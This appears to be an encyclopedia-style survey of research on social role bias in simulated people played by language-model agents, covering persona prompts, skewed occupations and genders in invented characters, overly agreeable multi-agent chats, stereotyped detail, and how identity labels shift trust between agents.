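# Social role bias in language-model agents: how assigned identities change the behaviour of simulated people

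## How a language model is made to play a person

Social role bias is the tendency of simulated people to follow stereotypes about social roles such as nurse, mother or manager. The simulated people are characters that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes on request. Researchers use them to rehearse surveys and experiments, and companies use them to try out products. Researchers often have several characters talk to one another and study the conversation. A few words about who a character is can change how it argues, whom it trusts and what it agrees to, often in stereotyped ways.

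### Prompts and personas

A language model estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given all the tokens before it, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

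The prompt is the text the user supplies. A persona is the part of the prompt that specifies who the character is. It works as "eat" does in the example, by making some continuations more likely and others less likely. The model has no separate store of characters, such as nurses or teenagers.

Personas vary widely in length. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, used a single line, "You are" followed by a label such as "woman" or "Asian", and asked the model to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested both a bare list of sex, age, education and income and a biography of 120 to 150 words that a model wrote from such a list. The survey platform in *Anamnesis* (2026) uses life histories several paragraphs long. Some personas describe a real individual. In *When Can Digital Personas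 Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), the prompt included 34 background variables for a respondent and, in some conditions, a summary of that person's earlier answers.

The wording of a persona prompt affects the result, as does its length. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the prompts from 47 papers by how they assign the role and how they signal identity. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are…"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of…"), or open with a mock interview in which the character states its own race or gender. It can signal identity by a plain label, by a labelled category ("gender: female") or only by a name such as Ms. Garcia. The study tested all nine combinations on five models and 15 demographic groups. The models portrayed the same group differently depending on the combination, and names and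 interviews produced less stereotyped portraits. Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas came back in another language, against at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group, a gap that is hard to attribute to any real difference between people.

### Why simulate people at all

Human participants cost money, take time and tire of long questionnaires, and some groups are hard to reach. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, list avoiding these problems among the attractions of simulated participants, along with the more speculative hope of questioning people from the past. Simulation appeals to companies for similar reasons. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes how PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive simulated the responses to 57 surveys about personal-care products. The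 simulation reproduced people's ranking of the products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that human answers show on a repeat test.

Much of this work goes back to a 2023 article by Argyle and colleagues in a political science journal. They took the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US public opinion, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent from recorded details such as race, gender, age, party and church attendance. They gave each backstory to GPT-3, a model from 2020, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name. They called the resulting set of simulated voters, one for each respondent, a silicon sample. The simulated vote matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. Among independents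 with no party leaning, the match fell to between 53% and 62%, not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues expected the模simulated answers to match the overall pattern of human answers, and did not claim to reproduce individuals. They saw the method mainly as a cheap way to prepare studies of real people, and one of their three studies cost $29 to run.

The method splits the problem in two. Let B stand for a person's background and V for a vote. The overall vote is then

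P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds,

where P(B) is how common a background is and P(V | B) is how people with that background vote. Internet users do not mirror the electorate, so a model trained on their writing has a skewed P(B). Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backgrounds in a nationally representative survey. The model then had to supply only P(V | B), and the method is as good as the model's grasp of that part.

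Results since then have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found close agreement with human data while others found distorted groups. Newer models still have the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 in two modes, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies one mechanical reason. The usual procedure treats each call to the model as a fresh draw from the persona's range of likely answers. In the test, a model that could correctly describe a 70–30 split gave the same answer 200 times out of 200 when it had to produce one answer per call. Researchers still dispute whether synthetic respondents (persona-prompted models whose answers stand in for people's) can ever replace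 participants.

### Several agents in one chat

Simulating a conversation takes more code than simulating a survey, which needs only a question and an answer. An agent, as the term is used here, is a language model with instructions, a conversation history and a turn to speak or act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that assembles each prompt and handles each reply. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so for an agent to respond to what others have written, the harness must copy their messages into its prompt every time.

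In a multi-agent chat, every speaker is an agent that reads what the others have written. Suppose three of them are discussing a town library. The second might receive a prompt like this invented one:

> You are Person 2, a 52-year-old nurse with two teenage sons. The group is discussing whether the library should close on Sundays. Person 1, a hotel manager, wrote: "Hardly anyone comes on a Sunday, and the staff cost double." Answer in a sentence or two, or write "pass" if you have nothing to add.

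The model might reply, as the nurse, that Sunday is the only free day some families have, and ask whether the library could open for the afternoon. The harness adds this message to the history and calls the model again with the persona of Person 3, a retired bus driver. The model replies that an afternoon sounds fair. On the manager's next turn, the prompt contains all three messages, and the model might reply, "All right, afternoons only." In many experiments, one model writes all the parts.

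The rules for taking turns differ between studies. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025), agents spoke in a fixed rotation and could choose to stay silent. In Li and colleagues' problem-solving task, all agents answered at once so that none could gain from speaking first.

The manager in the example showed conformity, which means that an agent drops its own answer or stance for another agent's. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether the manager changed its position because of the argument or because a nurse made it. To find out, a researcher has to keep the messages the same and change the labels. Li and colleagues did this by writing the agents' opening answers in advance and attaching different personas to those answers. They also paired agents that had personas with a default agent, which had none.

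### What social psychology means by a role

Assigning an agent the role of "nurse" creates expectations before it has written anything. *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* (Koenig and Eagly, 2014) defines a role as a set of expectations that goes with a social position in a particular type of setting. A school teacher, for example, has many obligations as a teacher at school but hardly any when visiting another city. Membership of a group, such as women or Hispanics, stays with a person across settings. Personas mix the two kinds of label, and research on simulated people generally treats them together.

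Social role theory, which Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood developed, explains how roles and groups come to be linked. *Biosocial Construction of Sex Differences and Similarities in Behavior* (Wood and Eagly, 2012) begins with the division of labour between men and women. People see who does which work and infer traits from it. If women look after the children and men fight the wars, observers conclude that women are caring and men are brave. They also tend to regard these traits as inherent to each sex. These shared beliefs then shape behaviour, because people encourage others to conform to them and adopt them as standards for themselves. Wood and Eagly also give hormones a part in this process. The resulting behaviour makes the original division of labour look sensible, which helps to keep it in place.

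Koenig and Eagly tested the theory on groups other than the two sexes. They asked Americans which occupations they had seen members of 45 groups hold unusually often. The answers were generally accurate where US labour statistics allowed a check. People's stereotypes of each group closely matched the traits they associated with its typical jobs. In another experiment, participants read that a group would hold different jobs in future. The traits they then predicted for the group depended more on the new jobs than on the current stereotype.

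How much of this applies to a language model is a matter of judgement. A model has not watched anyone work, but it has learned from a great deal of text by people who have, so its output probably reflects the links they draw between jobs and traits. The second half of the theory applies less well, because Wood and Eagly describe men and women who meet with approval and disapproval over years and have identities to live up to, while an agent has only a persona and whatever the other agents have written so far.

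### Two things called social role bias

One kind of social role bias concerns which people a model invents. Bian and colleagues use the term only in this sense, for the surplus of professionals and managers that appears when a model makes up ordinary people. The other kind concerns how a character behaves once the prompt has given it an identity. For example, Li and colleagues swapped the labels "woman" and "man" in groups of agents working on hard science questions, leaving the opening answers unchanged. The answers of agents with the woman persona were 8.4% more likely to become the group's final decision.

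The two errors correspond to the two factors in the formula above. Inventing too many managers is an error in P(B), which a researcher can correct by drawing the characters from a census. This doesn't correct P(V | B), so a nurse drawn from the census may still behave like a nurse in a television serial. The two errors can also combine when a model plays a character that a model partly invented. The biographies in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* started from four facts, and the prompt left the model to add a name, a race, hobbies, an occupation and a family situation.

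### When a difference between groups is an error

Real nurses and hotel managers differ in some respects, so a simulation is not stereotyped just because it portrays them differently. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, compare two occupations. About 90% of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024, so a simulation that made half of them women would be less accurate. Pharmacists in the United States were once mostly men but are now about 60% women, so a simulation that still portrayed them mainly as men would be wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make a similar point about legal facts, such as the US military draft applying only to men. They tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire when a correct answer must distinguish between groups.

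Many stereotypes start from a real difference and exaggerate it. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies a formula for this "kernel of truth" idea. If two groups' real average answers are m₁ and m₂, the stereotyped estimate for the first group is (1 + γ)m₁ − γm₂, where γ measures the exaggeration and a value of zero gives the true average. If the real averages are 6 and 5 on a ten-point scale, applying the formula to both groups with γ = 1 gives estimates of 7 and 4. The groups are still in the right order, but the gap is three times its real size, and nobody could detect the error without the human averages. Actual cases can be more extreme. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% among simulated ones.

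The standard for accuracy also depends on the task. Lutz and colleagues expect simulated survey answers to differ between groups as real answers do, but they treat differences in self-descriptions as a warning sign, because there is little evidence that people's self-descriptions differ by race and gender alone. Accuracy can even require reproducing prejudice. Anthis and colleagues point out that if English people hold mistaken views about the French, a faithful simulation of English people should include those views.

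Comparing an agent that has a persona with a default agent shows how far the persona label changed the behaviour, which is what Li and colleagues set out to measure. The comparison cannot show whether the change is an error, because that depends on how people who fit the label actually behave.

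## The chat-room experiment that named the bias

Bian and colleagues named social role bias in an experiment published in October 2025. They ran thousands of multi-agent chats and compared the transcripts with conversations between people. They concluded that the models produce a "Utopian" society in which most characters have good jobs and nearly everyone agrees. The findings about jobs and agreement rest on separate measurements, each with its own weaknesses.

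### How the chat rooms worked

The experiment used eight models: GPT-4o, o3 and an older GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, three versions of Meta's Llama, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two of them, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Newer models have since surpassed all eight.

Each setting had 50 topics. The model made up ten, such as how people would adapt if all technology stopped working for a week. Another ten each consisted of three random keywords from TopicalChat, a collection of human conversations. The other 30 were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance.

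The model wrote the characters for half of the conversations, and the other characters came from PersonaChat, a dataset of short personas written by crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks). One PersonaChat persona has a cute laugh, is still in love with an ex-boyfriend and works in a publishing building.

The characters spoke in rotation. In each prompt, Bian and colleagues asked the agent for two or three sentences and told it to stay silent if it had only something repetitive or irrelevant to add. Conversations ended at 30 messages in groups of up to five and at higher limits in larger groups. The researchers ran one conversation for each combination of eight models, 50 topics, two sources of characters and five group sizes (2, 3, 4, 5 and 8), for a total of 4,000. They ran another 400 with the smallest Llama model in groups of 12, 16, 24 and 32.

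### Too many professionals

Bian and colleagues prompted each model to invent a character who is "ordinary, common, diverse and follows real social distribution patterns". Each model invented 1,100 people, except the smallest Llama, which invented 5,300. The researchers sorted these characters into the major groups of the International Standard Classification of Occupations and compared the result with the International Labour Organization's estimates of global employment in 2023.

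Professionals, such as teachers, nurses, engineers and lawyers, make up 10.4% of the world's workers. Their share of the invented characters ranged from 26.6% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 62.2% for Llama 4. Managers make up 3.5% of real workers and as much as 13.5% of the invented characters, in Llama 4. Farm, forestry and fishery workers and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, together hold 40.2% of the world's jobs but held only 0.7% to 6.4% of the invented ones. Bian and colleagues found a similar tilt towards professionals in books.

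Another language model classified each character three times, and the majority answer counted. When the researchers labelled 100 characters by hand, they agreed with the classifier on 83. If all 17 disagreements were characters wrongly counted as professionals, a correction of that size would eliminate DeepSeek-Reasoner's surplus but leave Llama 4 with about 45%. The shortage of farm and elementary workers would remain after any such correction, because even the best model would reach only about 23%.

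The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The global figure includes many farmers in poor countries, but the prompts were in English, and the five characters in the one conversation that Bian and colleagues print all live in the United States. An accurate cast of Americans would have a far smaller share of farm workers than the world does, and a larger share of professionals. European figures support this but don't show how large the difference is. Nearly three in four EU workers are in services, according to Eurofound (2024), the EU's agency for research on working life, though that category includes hospital cleaners as well as surgeons. The share of professional jobs in the EU has also doubled, according to another Eurofound report.

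DeepSeek-Reasoner's 26.6% may therefore be little or no exaggeration when compared with a rich economy. That comparison does less to explain Llama 4's figures, because professionals and managers hold about 76% of its jobs, which leaves about a quarter for all other workers, including shop assistants, drivers, builders and cleaners. The bias is probably real in the models at the top of the range, but the global comparison makes it look larger than it is.

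The prompt may also contribute, because it asked for one person at a time. A schoolteacher is a good answer to a request for one ordinary person, but a thousand such answers don't reproduce the mix of jobs in a workforce. The same difficulty made a model give one answer 200 times when it should have split its answers 70–30.

### Who holds the invented jobs

A larger study, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of the global baseline by fixing the job and the country in the prompt. It asked four models for profiles of people in 41 US occupations, usually 10,000 per occupation and model, and compared more than 1.5 million results with official US labour statistics. This tests what kinds of people the models place in each job, but not how common they make each job.

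The models mostly assigned one gender to each job. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. The researchers measured variety with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each gender's share of the profiles. Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. Real US occupations averaged 0.66, while the models averaged between 0.15 and 0.45. This is an example of flattening, or showing too little variety among the members of a group.

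The gender that a model picked usually matched the real majority, but in 27 of 164 combinations of job and model it was the opposite one. Twenty of those 27 reversals put women in the majority of a job that men dominate. Only 23% of US chefs are women, yet all four models made most chefs women. Gemini 2.5 made 85% of software developers women, against 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute such reversals to training that promotes diversity. If they are right, training that corrects a stereotype can replace one inaccurate population with another.

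Race showed a different pattern. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of Hispanic workers was 17 percentage points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. The share of Black workers was 9 points too low, leaving almost none in many occupations. Gemini came close to the real amount of racial variety overall, but still made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. The share of white workers was 31 points too low, probably in part because the official categories overlap. One person can count as both white and Hispanic in the official data, but the models gave fewer than 1% of characters more than one label.

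The models did not reproduce some real inequalities. Three of the four typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, whereas the median gap between men's and women's pay in the US was $7,592 a year across the occupations that could be compared.

Results from other studies differ on which gender the models favour. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant. The model overestimated the share of women in nearly all of 84 occupations, compared with official US data. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people from answers to a personality test alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, two Llama models produced more men, and GPT-4o made about 29% of its characters non-binary.

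Researchers can assign characters' jobs themselves, but the model still fills in the details they leave unspecified. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) describes 310 characters whose jobs followed the 2021 census for England and Wales. GPT-4 wrote a biography for each job with no instruction about gender, and produced 200 men and 102 women.

The skew can also pass from one invented character to the next. In *Identity by Design*, Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues studied a system in which a model first writes a profile of a psychologist. An agent with that profile then writes the profiles of a project manager, several experts and a final decision maker. They made the psychologist male, female or non-binary, or left the gender open, and collected 42,045 profiles from 13 models. GPT-4o mini then labelled the gender of each profile, with the following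 results for the experts:

| Psychologist's gender in the prompt | Female experts | Male experts | Non-binary experts | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left open | 57.9% | 33.3% | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Female | 47.6% | 46.7% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Male | 75.6% | 18.2% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Non-binary | 51.0% | 10.5% | 25.4% | 13.1% |

A male psychologist led to more female experts, which might mean that the models balance the genders in a cast. Non-binary experts were rare unless the psychologist was non-binary. The profiles leaned towards women overall, but models differed widely, even successive versions of the same one. When the psychologist's gender was unspecified, about 75% of the profiles from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were female, while about 75% of those from Claude Sonnet 4 were male.

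The gender labels are the weak point of this study, as Rampazzo and colleagues acknowledge. Many profiles reveal gender only through style, so GPT-4o mini had to guess, and it may have labelled some warm profiles female because of its own stereotypes.

These studies support the claim that a model tends to produce one kind of person for each request, and that the kind depends on the model and the wording. They do not support the broader claims that models favour prestigious people or women. Someone who draws simulated people from a census should therefore take job, gender and race from it together.

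### A shared polite voice

The job count does not measure how the characters behave, and Bian and colleagues did not compare how their invented managers and labourers talked. Their findings on conversation apply to simulated characters in general.

They used four measures for the conversations:

- **Similarity.** An older language model, BERT, turns each message into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists, a·b / (|a||b|), is closer to 1 the more alike the messages are in meaning.
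- **Keyword persistence.** A program scores the important words in each message, and a word's average score over the whole conversation, with zero wherever it is absent, shows how long it stays in play.
- **Sentiment.** A program called VADER rates how positive or negative each message is.
- **Word categories.** A program called LIWC counts how often each speaker uses certain kinds of words, such as negations or informal language.

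The simulated conversations differed from the human ones on all four. Each message was more similar to the one before it in the chat and to the same character's previous turn, and this similarity tended to grow as a conversation went on. Words from the first seven turns continued to be used for longer. If the first speaker mentioned a park, for instance, the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there. The messages were also more positive and contained fewer words of disagreement or negation. The agents used more words about reasoning and goals than people did, but less informal language and fewer words about emotions and social life.

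The sample conversation, which o3 wrote, illustrates these numbers. Five characters discuss whether scientists should bring back extinct species by cloning. They are a teacher in Atlanta, an assistant shop manager in Chicago, a nurse in Seattle, a factory technician near Dayton and a retired receptionist in Orlando. Nobody objects to anything during the conversation. All five begin by saying that protecting living species should come first, and by the fifteenth message they have all endorsed a small pilot project to help turtles in Illinois. They spend much of the second half arranging to meet on a Saturday in April to restore the turtles' wetland, without mentioning that they live in five different states, and by the end they are discussing snacks and first aid.

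### How far the human comparison holds

The human conversations came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, which both consist of two-person chats between crowd workers. Bian and colleagues also used two-speaker simulations when they compared individual models with people, but the tasks differed. The PersonaChat workers were themselves playing assigned characters and were told to chat naturally while working in their character's traits, which encourages changes of subject. The agents saw a set topic in every prompt and were told not to say anything irrelevant. In addition, 30 of the 50 simulated topics were debates, the type that produced the most similar messages. Some of the agents' extra similarity and persistence must come from this set-up.

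The mismatch may work the other way for disagreement. Strangers who are paid for a friendly chat have little reason to argue, so neighbours at a council meeting would probably differ from the agents even more than the crowd workers did. The significance tests don't show how large the gap is, since with 178,824 simulated and 319,816 human messages, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

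The results for larger groups are weaker, because they come from a single small model and were not compared with human groups. In that model, neighbouring messages became less alike as groups grew from two to four speakers, and then more alike. Characters' messages most resembled their own earlier ones in groups of about eight. The tone became steadily more positive above five speakers. Bian and colleagues liken this to an echo chamber. But the limit of 150 messages left each character in a group of 32 with fewer than five turns on average, so the number of turns per character changed along with group size.

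The source of the personas made a modest difference. Neighbouring messages were less alike when the personas came from PersonaChat than when the model had written them, but individual characters often repeated themselves more, perhaps because a short list of traits gives an agent little to draw on.

The two reasoning models came closer to the human conversations. Both were less positive than the other models and less attached to the opening topic, and o3's tone was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people in TopicalChat. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning may interrupt the habit of pleasing. Two models are weak evidence for that, since their training also differs from that of the others in other ways. The turtle conversation, which came from the model with the most human-like tone, is a further reason for caution because it shows that a model can score well on tone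 while its characters still agree about everything.

### Stereotyped detail

The turtle volunteers share one opinion, but their backgrounds show in almost every message. The Buddhist nurse cites the Bodhisattva ethic, the factory technician who volunteers as a firefighter compares extinction to a wildfire, and the Puerto Rican grandmother promises a salsa playlist. Their identities shape their vocabulary and reasons but have little effect on their conclusion.

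*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Penn State, found similar details when it compared simulated people with real ones. It analysed 126 Americans' answers to six open questions about such things as their average day, values and skills. It then put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using personas that matched those people. The personas ranged from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 simulated people.

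The researchers identified each group's distinctive words by comparing how often a word appeared in that group's answers and in those of white personas, adjusting for how common the word was overall. These words included "abuela" (grandmother) and "salsa" for the Hispanic personas, "kimchi" and "immigrant" for the Asian ones, and "resilience", "jazz" and "Atlanta" for the Black ones. The Black teacher in the turtle conversation, which came from a different model, also lives in Atlanta. Real people of every group wrote mostly about ordinary things such as work, family and friends.

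Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes an agent playing a 50-year-old African American woman that brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Such details are hard to object to individually because a real woman might mention one or two of them, but people rarely mention them all.

The stereotypes are also flattering, which makes them easy to miss. On a scale from −1 to 1, the answers of Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 for positive sentiment, against 0.48 for Hispanic participants. Readers had a similar impression in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), where they compared ten AI-written personas with ten by people who had little experience of writing them. They could tell the two kinds apart, and found the AI-written ones clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

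Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. By their measure, answers from different racial groups were about three to four times as far apart among simulated people as among real ones. A fuller profile reduced this exaggeration but did not eliminate it. Within groups, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones. With race alone in the prompt, they varied least for Native American and Asian personas and most for white ones, while the real groups hardly differed in how much their answers varied. The published scores for variety are higher than the printed formula allows, so their order is more informative than their size.

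The comparison isn't quite even. Each simulated person received a prompt that stated its race, while the participants answered questions about themselves. Lutz and colleagues found that direct labels tend to produce more stereotyped portraits than names do. The survey also asked participants for at least 500 words per answer but took no more than 30 minutes, so most of them presumably wrote much less, which would have left less room for grandmothers and music. Neither difference explains why the models varied their white characters more than their Asian ones, since all the simulated people had the same kind of prompt.

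These findings are compatible with those of Bian and colleagues, although one study found characters too alike and the other found groups too different. Characters share a tone and take similar positions, but differ in the details that signal who they are. A researcher who reads a few transcripts will notice those details first and may mistake them for a real diversity of views.

### When the differences disappear

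On some tasks even these differences vanish, which Suresh (2025) calls context collapse in *Two-Faced Social Agents*. Suresh had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 15 school students from poorer, middling and richer families, including a farm child who struggles with basic algebra and a prodigy taking university mathematics. In these roles, the models answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test, under three levels of stress. They also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as how they would spend a windfall.

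GPT-5 and Gemini answered every mathematics question correctly for every student, including the one who struggles with algebra. Real students from poorer families do worse on this test. In 2007, students with family incomes below $30,000 averaged 463 in mathematics and those with family incomes above $100,000 averaged 556, on a scale from 200 to 800. Suresh converts this difference to 15.5 percentage points.

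Claude's students did differ, but in the wrong direction, with the poorer ones getting 95.0% right and the richer ones 91.1%. With only 15 students, the difference could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when Suresh raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6. The difference reappeared in a second run with 45 students and 54 questions, at temperature 0 only, and this time it was statistically significant. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may have led the model to overcompensate, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

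On the preference questions, all three models gave different answers for richer and poorer students. The average effect was between 0.52 and 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large. The differences were strong on questions such as risk and choice of college, but absent on eight of the 16, including attitudes to student loans and health insurance. Suresh concludes that the models answer in character when a task is a matter of taste but not when it has a correct answer.

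The mathematics results for two of the models may have a simpler explanation. The questions were too easy for them, and if every character gets a perfect score, the scores cannot differ. An agent that can answer a question correctly will probably do so unless the prompt makes clear that it should reproduce a student's mistakes. Whatever the explanation, a teacher could not use these simulated students to find out which questions real students would get wrong.

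The preference results need to be checked against the preferences of real students. Suresh did not make this comparison, so a large difference between rich and poor characters could be accurate or a stereotype. Suresh advises validating a simulation separately for each kind of task, because success with opinions is weak evidence of how the same characters will handle a problem.

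## How race, gender and group labels change trust between agents

Agents in a chat can see each other's labels, which may affect whose answers they accept. Before studying this question, researchers tested personas one at a time. In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues studied toxic language from ChatGPT in assigned roles. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that demographic personas could lower a model's scores on reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues note that these losses followed stereotypes, such as the belief that Black people are bad at mathematics.

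Later single-agent tests were larger. *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 33,000 questions to ten models in 550 roles. Removing the role from the prompt reduced biased answers by 23.8% on average. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 declined to answer when asked whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs. When told to suppose they were architects, GPT-4o-mini chose the Asian architects and Llama 3 chose the European ones. The researchers had asked for roles likely to discriminate against others, so ordinary roles may have a smaller effect. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), racial personas also lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on tasks with several steps, by up to 19%.

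### One label at a time

Li and colleagues swapped the labels "woman" and "man" as part of a larger study of agents in pairs. They used 455 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 854 debate claims, such as the claim that not all police officers should have to wear body cameras. They left out claims that explicitly mentioned gender or race. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and newer models have since replaced all three.

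On a science question, one agent's prewritten answer was correct and its partner's was wrong. In a debate, one agent argued against its partner's stance. The researchers recorded whether the agent with a persona or the default agent changed its position after one exchange. They repeated this for five gender labels (woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary) and four race labels (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic).

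Two scores summarise the results for a persona p:

- **Trustworthiness, T(p)**, is the share of cases in which the default agent adopts the position of the agent with persona p.
- **Insistence, I(p)**, is one minus the share of cases in which the agent with persona p adopts the default agent's position.

Both scores count changed answers. The first is called "trustworthiness" for convenience, but it does not show why the default agent changed its answer. The table gives T(p) in the debates for some personas.

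| Speaker's persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |
| Man | 71.6% | 40.8% | 76.7% |
| Woman | 77.0% | 44.6% | 80.4% |

At these rates, a White speaker would persuade GPT-4o in 664 of 1,000 debates. With the same arguments, a Hispanic speaker would persuade it in 763, a Black speaker in 775 and an Asian speaker in 787. The White speaker would therefore succeed in at least 99 fewer debates per 1,000 than any of the others.

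Most of this gap seems to come from higher trust in the other groups, although Li and colleagues describe it as lower trust in advantaged groups. A speaker with no label would win 679 debates (top row of the table). The White label lowers that number by only 15, while the other three labels raise it by 84 to 108. With the other two models, the gap between Black and White speakers also comes mostly from Black speakers winning more, although White speakers fell a little further below unlabelled ones.

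Across both tasks and all three models, the gap between the most and least trusted persona in a set averaged 6.7 percentage points, and the gap in insistence averaged 4.7 points. These effects are moderate compared with one measured without personas, where the rate at which GPT-4o changed its position differed by 22 points depending on which side of the claim it started from.

White personas were the least trusted racial group in all six combinations of model and task. Men were the least trusted gender in four of the six, but DeepSeek trusted them most on science questions. The claim that advantaged groups are also less insistent has weaker support. In the debates, GPT-4o and Gemini gave way most readily when playing a woman, and Gemini's White persona held out more often than its other racial personas.

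The pattern mostly held in longer conversations between two agents with personas. After five rounds of debate, Black agents persuaded White agents more often than the reverse, by nearly 10 points with GPT-4o and Gemini and by 24 with DeepSeek. On science questions, however, group size could reverse the effect. Li and colleagues compared groups in which only the Black agents started with the correct answer to groups in which only the White agents did. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, groups that agreed on an answer were right more often when the Black agents had started with the correct one. With Gemini, this was true of pairs, but the reverse was true of groups of four and six.

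### The effect of having any persona

Li and colleagues also measured how far personas moved an agent from its behaviour with no persona. In half of their 24 comparisons, this average shift was larger than the largest gap between any two personas. The clearest case was Gemini on science questions, where it kept its own answer 59.2% of the time with no persona but only 42% to 48% of the time with a racial one. This insistence fell by 13.7 points on average across the four racial personas, which differed from each other by at most 6.4 points.

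The instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities may partly explain this shift, because a label such as "Asian" or "White" does not suggest a graduate education in physics. An agent that takes the instruction literally has a reason to defer to a partner whose knowledge is not limited in this way. A study that compares personas only with one another would miss the shift.

A sentence about temperament can have a far stronger effect than a demographic label. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), one sentence describing the character as low in agreeableness eliminated conformity in all three model families tested. A prompt can evidently make simulated people disagree more, but this result is not evidence of how much real people would disagree.

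### Human attitudes or training against prejudice

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents' lower trust in men and White people echoes human behaviour, and they cite research on growing public distrust of elites. The comparison is loose because most men and most White people do not belong to an elite, and distrusting those who govern a country is different from hesitating to accept a stranger's answer to a physics question. A proper test would show people the same arguments under different labels, which Li and colleagues did not do.

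The other explanation is that developers train models to avoid prejudice and the training overcorrects. This fits the bonus for Black, Hispanic and Asian speakers better than a general distrust of elites does. A third possibility is that the model treats a label as evidence of relevant experience. Many people would give some weight to a Black speaker's experience of policing, for instance, and claims about the police remained in the debate set. But relevant experience would not explain Gemini's gender gap, which was 10.8 points on science questions and only 4.8 in debates.

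Results from newer models are more complicated. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic a guessing game. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to estimate which urn a chip came from. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model is not told this and must estimate the participant's reliability. An estimate of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because it is as likely to be false as true.

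The researchers changed only the description of the participant, from "another participant" to, for example, "a Black male professor". They ran 30 sessions for each of 22 descriptions and tested some of the models at two levels of reasoning effort.

The largest racial difference appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort. It set the reliability at exactly 0.5, and so ignored the report, in 46% of sessions with a Black participant and 9% of those with a white one. In the remaining sessions it rated Black participants slightly higher, at 0.85 against 0.81. The average reliability it assigned was therefore

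Black: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69
white: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78.

The model gave Black participants more credit when it assessed them, but less credit across all sessions. An audit that excluded the sessions with no assessment would have concluded that the model favoured Black participants.

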